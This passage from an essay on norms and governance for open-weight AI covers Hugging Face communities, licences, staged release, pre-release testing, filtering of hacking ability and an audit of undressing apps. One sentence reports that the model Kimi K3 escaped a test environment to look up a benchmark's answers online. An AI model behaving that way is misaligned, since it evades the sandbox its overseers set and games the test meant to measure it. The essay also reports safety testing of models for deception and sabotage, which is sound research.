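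Sanctions were weaker still. GitHub suspended Jia Tan's account and the original maintainer took back control, but nobody knew who was behind the name, so the attacker lost only an identity created for the attack. Debian's identity checks had not helped either, because they covered its own members and not the people who write the thousands of outside programs it distributes. The attacker had also earned trust in the usual way, through years of useful work.

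The repair went smoothly because everyone who ran the compromised version wanted to replace it for their own protection. A person who downloads an adapter for making non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) wants it to work and has no reason to replace it with a safer one. The security record of open-source software is therefore a fair guide to how communities might deal with malicious model files that harm the people who download them. Members of r/LocalLLaMA already warn one another about such files. The record is a much poorer guide to misuse, because the user and the victim are different people.

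### Communities around models fade quickly

Choksi, Mandel and Benthall (2025), in *The Brief and Wondrous Life of Open Models*, looked for lasting communities on Hugging Face. They collected every comment and proposed change on the pages of 1,122,334 models between May 2022 and December 2024. Only 94,997 models, or 8.5 percent, had any. On average, activity on a model lasted 43 days and involved about two participants.

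Those averages must describe only the active models. The researchers counted 317,669 contributions, or about 3.3 per active model, which is consistent with two people contributing once or twice each. The other 91.5 percent of models had no discussion.

A sceptical reader could reply that open-source software looks much the same. Most projects on SourceForge had tiny teams and were abandoned, and Osborne and colleagues found that activity on Hugging Face is lopsided, as it is on GitHub. It would therefore be unfair to compare the average model with an exceptional project like Debian.

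Choksi and colleagues found that, among models with at least ten contributors, the largest communities had the steepest declines. In open-source software, by contrast, busy projects tend to last longer. Among models with at least 100 days of activity, participation peaked early, fell sharply over the first 50 days and then stayed low.

They attribute this to how models are developed. A program is never quite finished, and a newcomer can improve a few lines in an evening, but developers usually train a model once and publish the result. Changing the weights takes computing power, which the developers would rather spend on a successor. Outsiders are left to correct the documentation or ask for help, so the community around a model is made up of users. On the page of Whisper-large-v2, OpenAI's model for transcribing speech, one Hugging Face employee wrote 29 percent of the comments, mostly answering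 technical questions.

Geneformer, a model for analysing gene activity, is an exception. A researcher maintains it on behalf of a consortium, answers requests for data and code, and accepts substantial technical contributions from outsiders. Its makers placed few restrictions on the model and described in detail how they built it. The people involved have work to do together, which may matter more to a community's survival than access to the weights.

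Short-lived communities also lose a traditional check on leaders. Open-source developers who dislike how someone runs a project can fork it, which means copying the code and carrying on separately, so a leader who fears a fork has to listen to them. Much of the community around the office software OpenOffice forked it to create LibreOffice. Choksi and colleagues argue that users of AI models will probably have moved to a newer release before a fork could establish its own rules. They compare the turnover on Hugging Face to a hostile fork every 50 days.

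Changes to a model's weights are also harder to review than changes to code. A kernel maintainer can read a patch and argue with its author over a single line, but nobody can read a change to weights that way. Even a stable group of volunteers would need tests, and computers to run them on, to review one.

### Could norms live in groups that move?

People who leave one model may move on to another together. Choksi and colleagues tracked models made for MLX, Apple's software for running AI on its own chips. Comments surged around one release, died away and surged again around the next. Models for art, finance and role-play showed similar patterns, which the researchers call nomadic. Across the whole site, there were 769 percent more comments in the last three months of the data than in the first three.

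A norm could survive in such a group if members' reputations followed them from one model to the next. Suppose that good standing is worth 10 a week to a developer, that the chance of detection is 0.5, and that future benefits count as much as present ones. If her standing lasts only for the six weeks that people are interested in one model, she loses at most 60 if she is excluded, so the expected loss from breaking a norm is at most 30. If the same people remember her across models for two years, she loses up to 1,040, and the expected loss is up to 520. A breach that would be worth the risk in the first case could therefore leave her much worse off, on average, in the second.

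The calculation depends on people keeping the same names and on enough of them paying attention. The MLX data are discouraging on the second point, because a few contributors wrote most of the comments even during the surges, and many of the comments came from people who could not get a model to run. But Choksi and colleagues counted only activity on Hugging Face, and some groups may talk mainly elsewhere. EleutherAI, a volunteer research group that builds open models, talks mostly on the chat service Discord and uses Hugging Face largely to store weights. Its members may watch one another much more closely than the study could detect.

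Groups that move from open-source software to open-weight AI can also bring norms that weaken restrictions. Meta required people to request access to its Llama 3 model. Many people it refused complained on the model's page, and some users directed others to copies that did not need Meta's approval. These users were helping others, as good community members do, but they undermined Meta's control.

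Debian could refuse a troublesome developer access to its archive, but a nomadic group on Hugging Face has no archive of its own and can withhold only help, praise and attention. A few members may have enough influence for that to work. Much of one role-playing community's activity followed the releases of a single user, who published compressed, easy-to-run versions of chatbots. If someone in that position refused to convert models made for abuse, followers would be less likely to come across them.

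A foundation could give moving groups a more permanent home. *Multi-Ecosystem Modeling of OSS Project Sustainability* (2026) contrasts the incubators of Apache and similar bodies with GitHub, which offers optional tools for managing a project but has no central governance or formal incubation. Hugging Face is much more like GitHub. An incubator for open models could keep its mentors, release checks and membership rules even as new models replaced old ones. It would reach only developers who chose to join, just as Apache's graduates chose to follow its rules.

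### The freedom to use code for any purpose

Open-source norms mostly concern how people build and share code, including who reviews a change, who gets credit and what must accompany a copy. By long-standing principle, people may use the finished program however they like.

Debian had a large part in writing that principle down. Its 1997 guidelines became the basis of the Open Source Initiative's Open Source Definition. A licence that meets the definition may not discriminate against any person or group, or against any "field of endeavor". The definition gives business and genetic research as examples, but the rule applies equally to surveillance or weapons design.

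There are practical reasons for open-source licences not to restrict how software is used. A system such as Debian combines thousands of programs, and if each had its own list of forbidden uses, nobody could be sure which uses of the whole system were allowed. Moral terms can also be too vague to apply. One widely used program's licence required people to use it "for Good, not Evil". Debian classed that licence as non-free, and Apache barred it from its projects in 2016. Defenders of the principle add that licence terms would not deter someone willing to commit torture.

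Some developers think this evades responsibility. In 2018 a developer of Lerna, a tool for managing JavaScript code, changed its licence to exclude companies that worked with US Immigration and Customs Enforcement. Another maintainer soon reversed the change and removed him from the project. The following year the programmer Coraline Ada Ehmke published the Hippocratic License, which forbids using software to violate human rights. The Open Source Initiative replied that software under such a licence was not open source.

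Also in 2019, Seth Vargo withdrew code he had written for users of Chef's software, which the same immigration agency had bought. Chef restored the code from a copy, as the open licence allowed. Days later, after criticism from its own employees and others, Chef announced that it would not renew its contract with the agency. Public disapproval had achieved what Vargo wanted, although the licence gave him no power over how anyone used his work.

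The Open Source Initiative applied the principle to AI in its October 2024 definition, which requires that people be free to use a system "for any purpose and without having to ask for permission". BLOOM, the collaborative model that Garrido-Merchán offers as his main example of a commons, does not meet that definition because its licence forbids certain uses. Choksi and colleagues report that the initiative thought BLOOM would probably qualify if its makers adjusted some legal terms. A developer whose licence restricts use for safety reasons therefore breaks one of the oldest norms of the open-source community, from which open-weight AI took its name and much of its culture. Choksi and colleagues also suggest that such restrictions may mainly protect the publisher and may encourage groups devoted to defeating them.

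The Open Source Definition requires licences to allow use for any purpose, but it does not oblige anyone to host a program, improve it or help its users. Debian can decline to distribute a program, and a maintainer can reject a patch, without breaching the definition. An open-weight community could likewise follow the definition and still refuse to host adapters for non-consensual intimate imagery. It would only have to give up enforcing that refusal through the licence.

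### Enforcing the GPL

The General Public License (GPL), an open-source licence that Richard Stallman wrote in the 1980s to keep free software free, has a long history of enforcement. Anyone may alter and pass on a program under the GPL, but they must offer the source code under the same terms. The Linux kernel uses the GPL, and companies that sold routers and other devices running Linux often failed to supply the code.

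Developers worked out their own norms for dealing with GPL violations. In 2015 the Software Freedom Conservancy and the Free Software Foundation, two charities that enforce the GPL, published principles under which enforcers should approach a violator privately, put compliance before money and sue only as a last resort. In 2017 many Linux kernel developers promised that a first-time violator who fixed the violation within 30 days of a complaint would keep the right to use their code. These are graduated sanctions of the kind Ostrom described.

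The community has also punished a license enforcer. In 2016 the team behind netfilter, the part of Linux that filters network traffic, suspended its former leader Patrick McHardy after reports that he was using GPL claims to extract money from companies.

Companies take private letters seriously because a lawsuit may follow. In 2004 a court in Munich granted Harald Welte, another netfilter developer, an injunction that stopped a company from distributing its product until it complied with the GPL. So open-source software's most effective system of sanctions relied on the state for courts, though not for regulation, and the developers decided when to sue. Farmers in New Mexico who share water under old court agreements have a similar arrangement.

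Use-restricted licences for models could in theory work the same way, but the GPL is easier to enforce. A company that breaks it sells a product that anyone can buy and inspect. The company has an address and assets, and it can fix the breach by publishing some code. Someone who breaks a ban on sexual images of real people may do it at home under a false name, and no later compliance will undo the harm. The GPL also rests on copyright, and lawyers disagree about whether copyright protects model weights. Even if a court ruled that it does, the developer would still have to find out who had made the images.

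## Do developers keep to norms for releasing models?

A licence gives a developer little control over a model once other people have copies, so most of what a developer can do for safety comes before release. Four norms apply at that stage: developers should release a powerful model in steps, describe it honestly, attach limits on its use, and test it or filter its training data beforehand. All four have well-known supporters, but they differ in how many developers follow them and in what happens to those who don't.

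### Staged release

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that could generate unusually fluent text. The company feared that people would use it to produce fake news and spam, so it published only a small version with 124 million parameters. Larger versions followed in May and August, and the full model in November. Between releases, OpenAI and outside researchers looked for misuse and tested how convincing the text was. In one test, readers gave text from the full model an average credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the version released in August. By November OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

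OpenAI's delay in releasing the full GPT-2 model did not bind other developers. In June 2019 Connor Leahy, then a student in Munich, announced that he had built his own version and would publish it. He held it back after long conversations with people at OpenAI and elsewhere, partly because he wanted to support a habit of caution that might matter more for later models. But persuading Leahy did not keep a model of that size from being released. In August two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published one they had trained with about $50,000 of free cloud computing, and they faced no obvious penalty.

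Releasing progressively larger versions of a model did not become common practice. OpenAI offered its next model, GPT-3, only through its own service. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to researchers it had approved, and someone leaked them within about a week. That July, Meta offered Llama 2 to almost anyone who accepted its licence.

GPT-2's staged release took almost nine months. A shorter form of staging has since appeared, in which a company sells access to a finished model before publishing its weights. Moonshot AI opened Kimi K3 to customers on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights on 27 July. In between, the British and American governments' AI institutes tested it. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published on 23 July by NIST, the US standards agency, reported that K3 scored 32 percent on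 a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. NIST rated it above GLM-5.2, which had been the most capable open-weight model for hacking in June. Moonshot launched K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 23 October and promised to publish its weights 12 days later.

Twelve days is long enough for a quick outside test, but not for software companies to fix much. Moonshot also announced the weights' release date in advance, so the hosted period was more a delay than a test the model could fail. Thinking Machines, which publishes the open-weight Inkling models, proposes a stricter process in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. The company would give early access to people who defend computer systems, then let vetted defenders fine-tune the model and vetted researchers inspect its inner workings. The public would get monitored access before anyone could download the weights. Each step would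 depend on evidence from the previous one, and the company could stop before releasing the weights.

Thinking Machines doesn't specify what evidence is enough to move from one stage to the next, which is the hardest part of the proposal. It also has a commercial interest in the middle stages, because it runs Tinker, a service that lets people fine-tune models without unrestricted access to them. Still, the provider of such a service can watch for misuse and withdraw access.

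### Documentation

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card in 2019, while she was at Google. She later moved to Hugging Face, which built the card into its model pages. Uploaders get a template and can see other people's cards, and this probably did more to spread the practice than any agreement among developers.

How well developers follow the norm of documenting their models depends on what counts as documentation. In *Responsible AI in the OSS*, Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues looked for evaluation results and for any account of risks or limitations. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked only at the most downloaded models. The table compares their counts with the broader one by Laufer and colleagues.

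| Data | Models examined on Hugging Face | Share with each kind of documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Chakraborti and colleagues, June 2024 | 456,545 models ready for use | Evaluation: 15.9%; risks: 2.2% |
| Laufer and colleagues, 2025 | 1.86 million models | Any model card: 67% |
| Chae and colleagues, January 2026 | 500 most downloaded | Any model card: 99.6%; safety-specific fields: 75.2%; use policy: 21.2% |

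The three studies examined different models and looked for different things, so their figures do not show a steady improvement. They do show that popular models normally have a card, and that accounts of risks were rare across the site as a whole in 2024. The 75.2 percent figure is also generous, because Chae and colleagues identified safety content largely by its keywords, and they found that many safety sections offer only a general warning that the model "may generate harmful content". Readers cannot learn from such a warning which tests the developer ran, how the model failed, or how it responds to attempted misuse.

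Chae and colleagues also object that many developers train a model partly on text written by another model, but current cards rarely disclose this, so people who build on the model cannot tell where its safety behaviour came from. Their other objection is that a card only provides information and does not establish what people may do with the model or who is responsible when a later version causes harm. They propose a standard safety card that covers a model's ancestry and safety tests, together with a use policy and a licence that agree with each other. They note that European and Californian rules on disclosing risks apply mainly to models trained with very large amounts of computing power, which leaves most developers free to ignore the proposal.

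Developers seem to face little penalty for omitting this information. Among the 500 models, the number of downloads had almost no relation to how thorough the documentation was. The Qwen team wrote little about safety, while Meta and Google wrote a lot, yet Qwen's models are among the most popular on the site. Chakraborti and colleagues also examined 789 models that had entered Hugging Face's main public ranking of language models, and found that those with higher scores were less likely to document risks. The ranking's users did watch closely for developers who had trained on the test questions. Competitors have a reason to expose that kind of cheating because it hurts them, whereas a missing risk section mostly hurts people who aren't competing.

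Some developers are unsure whether the norm of documenting models applies to them. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating Uncertainties*, interviewed 17 people who had documented generative models on open platforms. Earlier studies had found that company staff generally knew what to write but lacked the time or support. The people Tang and colleagues interviewed questioned whether norms of responsible AI belonged in open-source settings, did not know how to measure some of the risks, and disagreed about whether the base model's developer or the fine-tuner should describe them. Fine-tuning can change a model so much that the base model's documentation cannot cover the new risks. Tang and colleagues cite an industry study in which certain fine-tuned models were 21 times more likely to produce toxic text than the models they were built from.

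Seventeen interviews are too few to show how common these doubts are. But a community would find it hard to punish people for breaking a duty if many of them don't believe they have it.

### Use-restricted licences

Licences that forbid specified uses spread quickly after BLOOM and the image generator Stable Diffusion adopted them in 2022. Meta, Google and DeepSeek later attached similar terms to some of their models. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) examined 1.7 million models on Hugging Face and found that almost 650,000 had a licence. Use-restricted licences covered 12.1 percent and conventional open-source licences 61.5 percent, which must be shares of the licensed models, since only about 38 percent of all the models had a licence. An earlier study put use-restricted licences above 20 percent, so their share may have fallen even as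 the number of models using them grew, but the two studies may have counted differently.

The terms of use are fairly consistent across models. The licences or use policies of BLOOM, Llama and Gemma all forbid harassment, for example, in somewhat different words. McDuff and colleagues also ran a website where developers could assemble a licence from 10 compulsory and 15 optional clauses. People made 308 licences there in 14 months, and clauses against deception and disinformation were among the most popular. Developers who choose to restrict uses therefore seem to agree on many of the restrictions, but 308 is tiny compared with the number of models on Hugging Face.

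The restrictions are meant to pass from one model to the next. A developer allows others to alter a model on condition that they impose the same limits on whoever receives the altered version. If one person in the chain leaves the condition out, everyone after that person may use the model without knowing that it exists. If every link independently carried the 15 percent chance of a changed licence that Laufer and colleagues found, the chance that the original licence would survive four links is

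0.85⁴ ≈ 0.52.

Restrictive licences change more often than permissive ones, so their chances would probably be worse.

AI-specific licences, most of which restrict uses, are dropped more often when people build applications from models than when they build models from datasets. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust the Label*, traced 232,270 chains that each ran from a dataset to a model on Hugging Face and then to an application on GitHub. These licences were kept in 55.8 percent of the steps from dataset to model and only 4.2 percent of those from model to application. StarCoder, a model that writes computer code, has such a licence. Of the 321 applications that used it and declared a licence of their own, 314 did not carry its terms forward. Permissive labels were kept from dataset to application in 95.1 percent of cases.

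The 4.2 percent figure shows that someone who reads an application's licence will seldom learn about the limits on the model it uses. It does not show that nearly all these developers broke the rules, because an application may call a model without including a copy of it, and a permissive label on the application may cover only its own code. Jewitt and colleagues argue that developers may not realise they have created a derivative work, but whether they have is a legal question that cannot be settled from a label. The study also covers only models that declare their training data, about 7 percent of those on Hugging Face.

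Carelessness may explain as much of the loss of licence terms as the open-source tradition of rejecting limits on use. Jewitt and colleagues cite an earlier audit in which more than 96 percent of permissively labelled models and datasets lacked the full licence text, which even permissive licences require. Developers have no ideological reason to leave that text out. Jewitt and colleagues also found that copyleft licences, such as the GPL, survived 39 percent of the steps from model to application. Programmers have used copyleft for decades and have software that warns them about it, and similar software could warn them about a model's terms.

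However, a warning would not show how people use the model. McDuff and colleagues call the tools for tracking adherence "severely lacking", because a program that scans code can detect that the code uses a model but not that its purpose is forbidden. Some developers also weaken their own terms. Alibaba has a usage policy for Qwen, but a user who violates it risks very little. The model cards don't mention the policy, and most of the models carry the Apache 2.0 licence. Chae and colleagues argue that such a licence grants rights too broad to be compatible with the policy.

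### Testing before release

Before it published the gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI tried to estimate the most harm someone could do with them after further training. It trained some versions to stop refusing harmful requests and others to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. It found that these versions were less capable than its closed model o3, which it had judged below its own threshold for high risk. It also found that gpt-oss might add slightly to what people could already do in biology with other open-weight models. OpenAI had postponed the release in July, saying it needed more time for safety tests.

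Thinking Machines later used a similar method on Inkling and credited OpenAI with the framework. It also ran its own tests for dangerous knowledge and harmful content, and gave early access to four outside organisations, which looked for ordinary misuse, harm to vulnerable users, help with weapons and hacking, and signs that the model might deceive or sabotage the people running it. When Thinking Machines trained the model to stop refusing requests, it found no help with weapons or hacking beyond what existing open-weight models offered.

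A norm might begin when one developer copies another's test. So far, this testing looks like a custom of well-funded companies. The ten video-model developers that Kamachee and colleagues examined reported no such tests.

Both OpenAI and Thinking Machines also relied partly on the marginal-risk test. Suppose each developer is willing to publish a model up to 5 percent more dangerous than the most dangerous one already released. Ten successive releases at that limit would raise the level of danger by 63 percent (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63) without any developer breaking the rule. Thinking Machines acknowledges that a finding of no added risk is "important but not sufficient", and says its approach must change as its models approach the frontier.

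### How much Moonshot held back

Moonshot went further and made its model less capable. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company noticed that the model kept getting better at finding and exploiting software flaws as training continued. It traced this to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in a later phase of trial-and-error learning. It removed both from the training of the version it planned to publish, but kept the ordinary coding tasks.

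Moonshot then compared versions on its own test, which uses recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. A model solves a task if it produces a working attack within three attempts.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removals | 90.5% |

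Without the removals, the new model would have gained 57.2 percentage points over K3. The removals cut that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth, and doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent. The released model still solves more than twice as many tasks as K3, so people who downloaded it got a much better hacking tool than Moonshot had offered before.

Filtering had an even smaller effect on what attackers can obtain. By Moonshot's count, DeepSeek's model was the most capable open-weight model for hacking. Publishing Moonshot's unfiltered version would have raised the best open score on the test from 85.7 to 90.5 percent. Withholding it fits Moonshot's stated aim of not releasing weights that extended the "absolute frontier" of hacking ability. Moonshot said that K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. Under that rule,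 its next model can be more dangerous if closed models have advanced.

Moonshot had reasons besides conscience to filter. Constantin reported that K3 had drawn scrutiny in August, when it escaped a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online, and that the White House had accused Moonshot in July of using banned Nvidia chips. InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of reporting by Reuters, adds that China had proposed export controls a week before the launch. The draft rules would ban exporting technology for generating malicious software with AI and restrict tools that find software flaws automatically. Moonshot must have begun filtering before the draft appeared, since it had to train the model after filtering, but it may have expected rules of some kind.

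Voluntary restraint of this sort is real but requires little sacrifice. Moonshot kept the coding skills that customers pay for, and K3.1 Pro came within a point of a leading closed model on a general coding test. Nobody has yet seen Moonshot give up an ability that its customers wanted. Outsiders can't repeat the comparison between the filtered and unfiltered versions without access to the unfiltered one. Moonshot has good reason not to publish it, but could let a trusted tester examine it privately. Even so, Maier calls the comparison rare, and it gives other developers something specific to match.

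Filtering may work better for biology than for hacking. Thinking Machines suggests that much dangerous biological knowledge consists of specific findings and procedures that a model learns from specific documents. Hacking seems to draw more on general programming skill, which would explain why so much of it survived Moonshot's cuts. Early experiments suggest that removing documents about weapons can weaken a model in that area without harming its other abilities. Thinking Machines still considers the question open, because a capable model might work out what the developer had removed.

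### The condemnation of GPT-4chan

Most breaches of release norms draw little comment, but one in June 2022 drew an organised response. Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning researcher with a popular YouTube channel, had fine-tuned an open language model on more than three years of posts from a 4chan board notorious for racist and misogynist abuse. He called the model GPT-4chan. He then ran bots on the same board, where they made more than 30,000 posts without disclosing that they were bots. He published a video about it and put the model on Hugging Face.

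Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a medical AI researcher in Adelaide, objected that Kilcher had experimented on people without their knowledge or any ethical review. Percy Liang and Rob Reich of Stanford University organised a public statement condemning the deployment, and hundreds of researchers signed it. The signatories accepted that there could be good reasons to train a model on toxic text, such as learning to detect it, but called the use of the bots irresponsible. They also admitted that AI researchers lacked shared norms for releasing and deploying models. Kilcher described the project as a prank and doubted that it had harmed anyone, given what the board was already like. Some people in the field defended him.

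Hugging Face first restricted and then disabled access to the model. By then people had downloaded it more than a thousand times.

The condemnation does not seem to have hurt Kilcher much. His channel continued, and within a year he was helping to lead OpenAssistant, an open project to build a chatbot, for which more than 13,000 volunteers wrote and rated conversations. In the earlier condition for compliance, g ≤ p × S, the probability of detection p was 1, because he announced the breach himself. But the sanction S was small, since his standing depended on an audience that mostly did not share the signatories' view. The controversy also raised g by bringing the video more attention.

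The episode may still have deterred some others. A young academic who needed a reference from one of the signatories would have had more to fear than Kilcher. It also showed that peers could organise quickly against a named person who acted conspicuously. An anonymous developer who quietly published a similar model would probably have attracted no such statement.

### The protein designers' commitments

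Researchers who use AI to design proteins form a narrower community and have tried to agree on norms in advance. The tools that help to design a vaccine might one day help someone design a toxin. After a meeting at the University of Washington in late 2023, a group of these researchers drew up values and commitments, which they published in March 2024 with more than 90 signatures.

The signatories promised to avoid research likely to cause overall harm, to help evaluate the risks of their AI tools and to report worrying practices. Their most concrete promise was to buy synthetic DNA only from companies that screen orders for dangerous sequences. A design on a computer is harmless until someone makes it, which usually means ordering DNA. The signatories could therefore remain committed to sharing their tools openly and concentrate on this later step, which is easier to control. There is no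 similar step to control when someone uses a language model to write a fraudulent email.

Their community is also more like the ones Ostrom studied. Many of its members know one another, publish under their own names, and depend on colleagues to review their papers and grant applications, so they have more to lose from a colleague's disapproval than Kilcher had.

But the commitments have no inspectors or penalties, and the one on DNA requires little change from people whose usual suppliers already screen orders. No comparable count shows whether signatories behave differently from other researchers. Some developers in neighbouring fields have accepted more demanding limits. When the Arc Institute built Evo 2, an open model of DNA published in 2025, it left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants. That choice made the model worse at some legitimate virology, and it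 can't be credited to the commitments alone.

### Who pays for restraint, and who gains

Part of Ostrom's second design principle is that people's contributions should match their benefits. A farmer who helped clean a Spanish canal got water from it, but a developer who restricts a model's release usually gets much less of the benefit of that restraint.

Suppose that filtering a model costs a developer 2 units in lost sales and extra work, and prevents 100 units of damage spread evenly over 1,000 companies, including the developer. Filtering is worthwhile for the companies as a group, but the developer itself avoids only 0.1 units of damage. If filtering also cuts the risk of a government ban by one percentage point, and a ban would cost the developer 100 units, it gains another 1 unit on average. That still leaves it 0.9 units worse off, so customers, peers or its own conscience would have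 to provide the remaining incentive to filter.

| Norm | What it costs the developer | What the developer gets back |
|---|---|---|
| Staged release | Time, during which a rival may publish first | Sales while nobody else can host the model |
| Documentation of risks | Work, and attention to the model's faults | Little that shows up in downloads |
| Use-restricted licence | Users who prefer fewer conditions | Some protection from blame |
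| Testing and filtering | Staff, computing power and sometimes ability | Warning of a scandal, and goodwill from governments |

The norms have lasted best in forms that benefit the developer. Releasing smaller versions of a model first earned OpenAI nothing, and the practice disappeared, while a short period of exclusive hosting lets a company sell a new model before competitors can run it. Developers fill in the parts of a model card that help people use the model and neglect the parts about risk. Large companies that face regulators test more than small ones, which face few consequences and may not be able to afford the tests. A hobbyist who releases a fine-tune gains almost nothing from following any of the four norms.

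Others could help fund or reward safety work. Thinking Machines plans grants for safety research, and a hub could rank models with a proper risk section higher in its search results, which would bring them more downloads. Tang and colleagues also recommend that communities recognize people for documentation.

Like Ostrom's farmers, developers also want to know that others are doing their share. Moonshot gave up first place among open-weight models on its own hacking test, and it cannot tell whether DeepSeek held anything back. Maier suggests that major developers could be asked to publish the same comparison between their filtered and unfiltered models. If they all did, each would at least know whether it was the only one holding back.

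## Does moderation on Hugging Face work?

When a developer publishes a model without effective safeguards, the hub that hosts it has the next chance to limit misuse. Hugging Face leaves much of this work to its users. They report what they think breaks the rules, the company expects the uploader to respond, and staff step in if that fails. Tang and colleagues cite Hugging Face's 2024 article about these reports, *Reports on the Hub*, whose full title includes the word "self-governance".

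The most detailed evidence on the results of moderation concerns Spaces, small apps that let people try a model in a web browser. Hugging Face had 1.5 million of them in July 2026, when the European non-profit AI Forensics published *Unmoderated by Design*, an audit of the site (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026). Spaces should be easier to moderate than models because Hugging Face hosts them and can switch one off for everyone at once, which nobody can do with downloaded weights.

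### From a report to an appeal

Hugging Face's content policy forbids sexual content made without explicit consent and any sexual content involving minors. According to *Hugging Face Content Policy*, a page from ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms, uploaders must also take "appropriate steps" beforehand to reduce the risk of people using their files to generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. ConductAtlas' index links this duty to Australian users, so it may not apply to everyone. The clause does not mention intimate images of adults. According to ConductAtlas' *Discretionary ML-Related Content Moderation*, staff may also act against content outside the listed categories if advances in AI create new risks.

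A user can report a model, dataset or app from a menu on its page. The user chooses a reason, such as an ethical or legal issue, and describes the problem, according to Hugging Face's *Moderation*. The site then opens a public discussion on that page. Reports about comments go to the company's moderation team instead, and people can email the company privately about a model or app.

Hugging Face gives the owner of a page the first chance to fix problems. In its 2023 policy announcement, the company wrote that it would encourage users and owners to settle conflicts together, "intervening only when necessary". Its *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3*, also from 2023, says owners should make reasonable efforts to address reports.

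One mild remedy is a "Not For All Audiences" label, which shows a warning before the page opens. Any user can propose the label, but it takes effect only if the owner accepts it, and visitors can dismiss the warning with one click. The label helps people avoid unwanted sexual or violent material, but it does not help a woman whose photograph someone else has altered.

If users flag a model as high risk, the company considers four stronger steps:

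- showing it less prominently in the trending list and in feeds;
- asking the owner to put it behind an access gate;
- asking the owner to make it private;
- disabling access, as it eventually did with GPT-4chan.

It can also suspend or close the uploader's account.

In *Illegal or restricted content*, the staff member no-mad flagged an app but let its owner keep editing it, which is one of the gentler options. Someone had privately reported the app, whose gallery of users' pictures contained material that broke the policy. To have the page restored, the owner had to remove the material or add safeguards, then reply to the notice. The notice also recommended checking users' pictures before displaying them.

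An uploader who disagrees with a decision can complain to Hugging Face. ConductAtlas quotes a clause from the policy that lets anyone still unsatisfied take the dispute to a certified outside body. That right comes from the European Union's Digital Services Act, so the most independent stage of the process exists because of a law.

### What AI Forensics tested

On 25 June 2026, the auditors collected up to 100 of the most-liked apps for each of 14 kinds of generative task. They used a language model to search the source code of those that produce images or video for any moderation the developers had added. Only 3 percent showed signs of checking the output, and none checked the user's request or the uploaded picture.

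Bouchaud and Semenzin do not state how many apps they audited. The number cannot exceed 1,400, so 3 percent is at most 42 apps. The language model may have misread some of the code, and the most-liked apps may differ from the rest of the 1.5 million. An app's code also does not show any resistance trained into the underlying model by its developer.

The auditors therefore also tested nine models behind the apps that Hugging Face's default ranking put at the top of its image-editing category. They gave each model an AI-generated picture of a person and a single plain request to undress her. Seven complied. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) notes that mainstream closed tools such as Gemini and ChatGPT refuse such requests.

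The auditors tested the models behind the apps, although press reports, including Stan's, described the result as seven of the nine most popular tools. A developer can add a filter to an app even if its model has none, but the code review suggests that few do, so the difference probably matters little in practice. Nine models are too few for a precise estimate of the whole site, and the auditors chose them by rank, not at random.

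To find out what people ask for, the auditors published their own image-editing apps and recorded the requests for a week. The apps always returned an error message instead of a picture. After the auditors removed duplicates, 1,081 requests in 33 languages remained, and an AI model sorted these requests into categories. The approximate numbers in the table are calculated from the percentages the auditors reported.

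| Requests | Reported share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| All requests | 100% | 1,081 |
| Sexual requests | 73% of all requests | 789 |
| Requests to undress or sexualise a person in the picture | 83% of sexual requests | 655 |
| Requests of that kind aimed at women | 95% of those 655 | 622 |
| Sexual requests aimed at a minor | 6.7% of sexual requests | 53 |
| Requests involving a recognisable public figure | 3.6% of all requests | 39 |

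About three in five requests were to sexualise someone in the uploaded picture. Hardly any of these people were famous, so a rule that protected only celebrities would have missed nearly all of them.

The percentages are shares of requests, and the auditors logged no accounts or internet addresses, so they cannot tell how many users were involved. Someone who got an error message might have reworded the request and tried again, and the auditors would have counted both versions. They also could not tell how many of the pictures showed real people, since some may have been AI-generated. They checked the AI model's sorting by hand for only some of the requests.

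Bouchaud and Semenzin call their 73 percent a lower bound because they did not advertise their apps for sexual use. That is reasonable when the comparison is with apps that are advertised that way, but less convincing for image editors in general, since a well-known tool for restoring old photographs may attract different users from a new app with no reputation. Even if the true share were a quarter of what they found, sexual requests would still be common.

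The audit also cannot measure what moderation prevents. If staff delete most harmful apps within hours, an auditor who arrives later sees only the ones staff missed. The audit does show that popular apps had almost no safeguards of their own and that people were trying to use such apps for abuse.

### How Hugging Face responded

AI Forensics sent its findings to Hugging Face before publication and included some of the company's feedback in the report. Hugging Face did not answer WIRED's questions about its moderation, according to the website jitendra.co.

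Hugging Face had said slightly more a year earlier, when Transformer asked about models for making sexual images of celebrities. Users had re-uploaded many of these models after another hub banned them. A spokeswoman said that staff were always working to identify such content and encouraged people to report it, but she did not answer when asked whether the company searched for it proactively. After Transformer sent a list of web addresses, Hugging Face removed some of the models but left others, and it did not ban the most prolific uploaders.

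Hugging Face's written policy does not appear to have changed since the audit. The last copy ConductAtlas managed to capture, on 21 October 2026, was still dated 10 April 2025. Hugging Face may have changed its practice without changing the text, but in August AI Forensics still found several apps on the site that could digitally undress people.

Public officials reacted faster. Loupia (2026) reported in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* on 30 July that Sarah El Haïry, France's high commissioner for children, was referring the findings to the European Commission, the French media regulator and the police service that handles reports of illegal online content. The same day, the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) published a letter asking what review an app gets before it goes public.

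### Why nobody reports the harm

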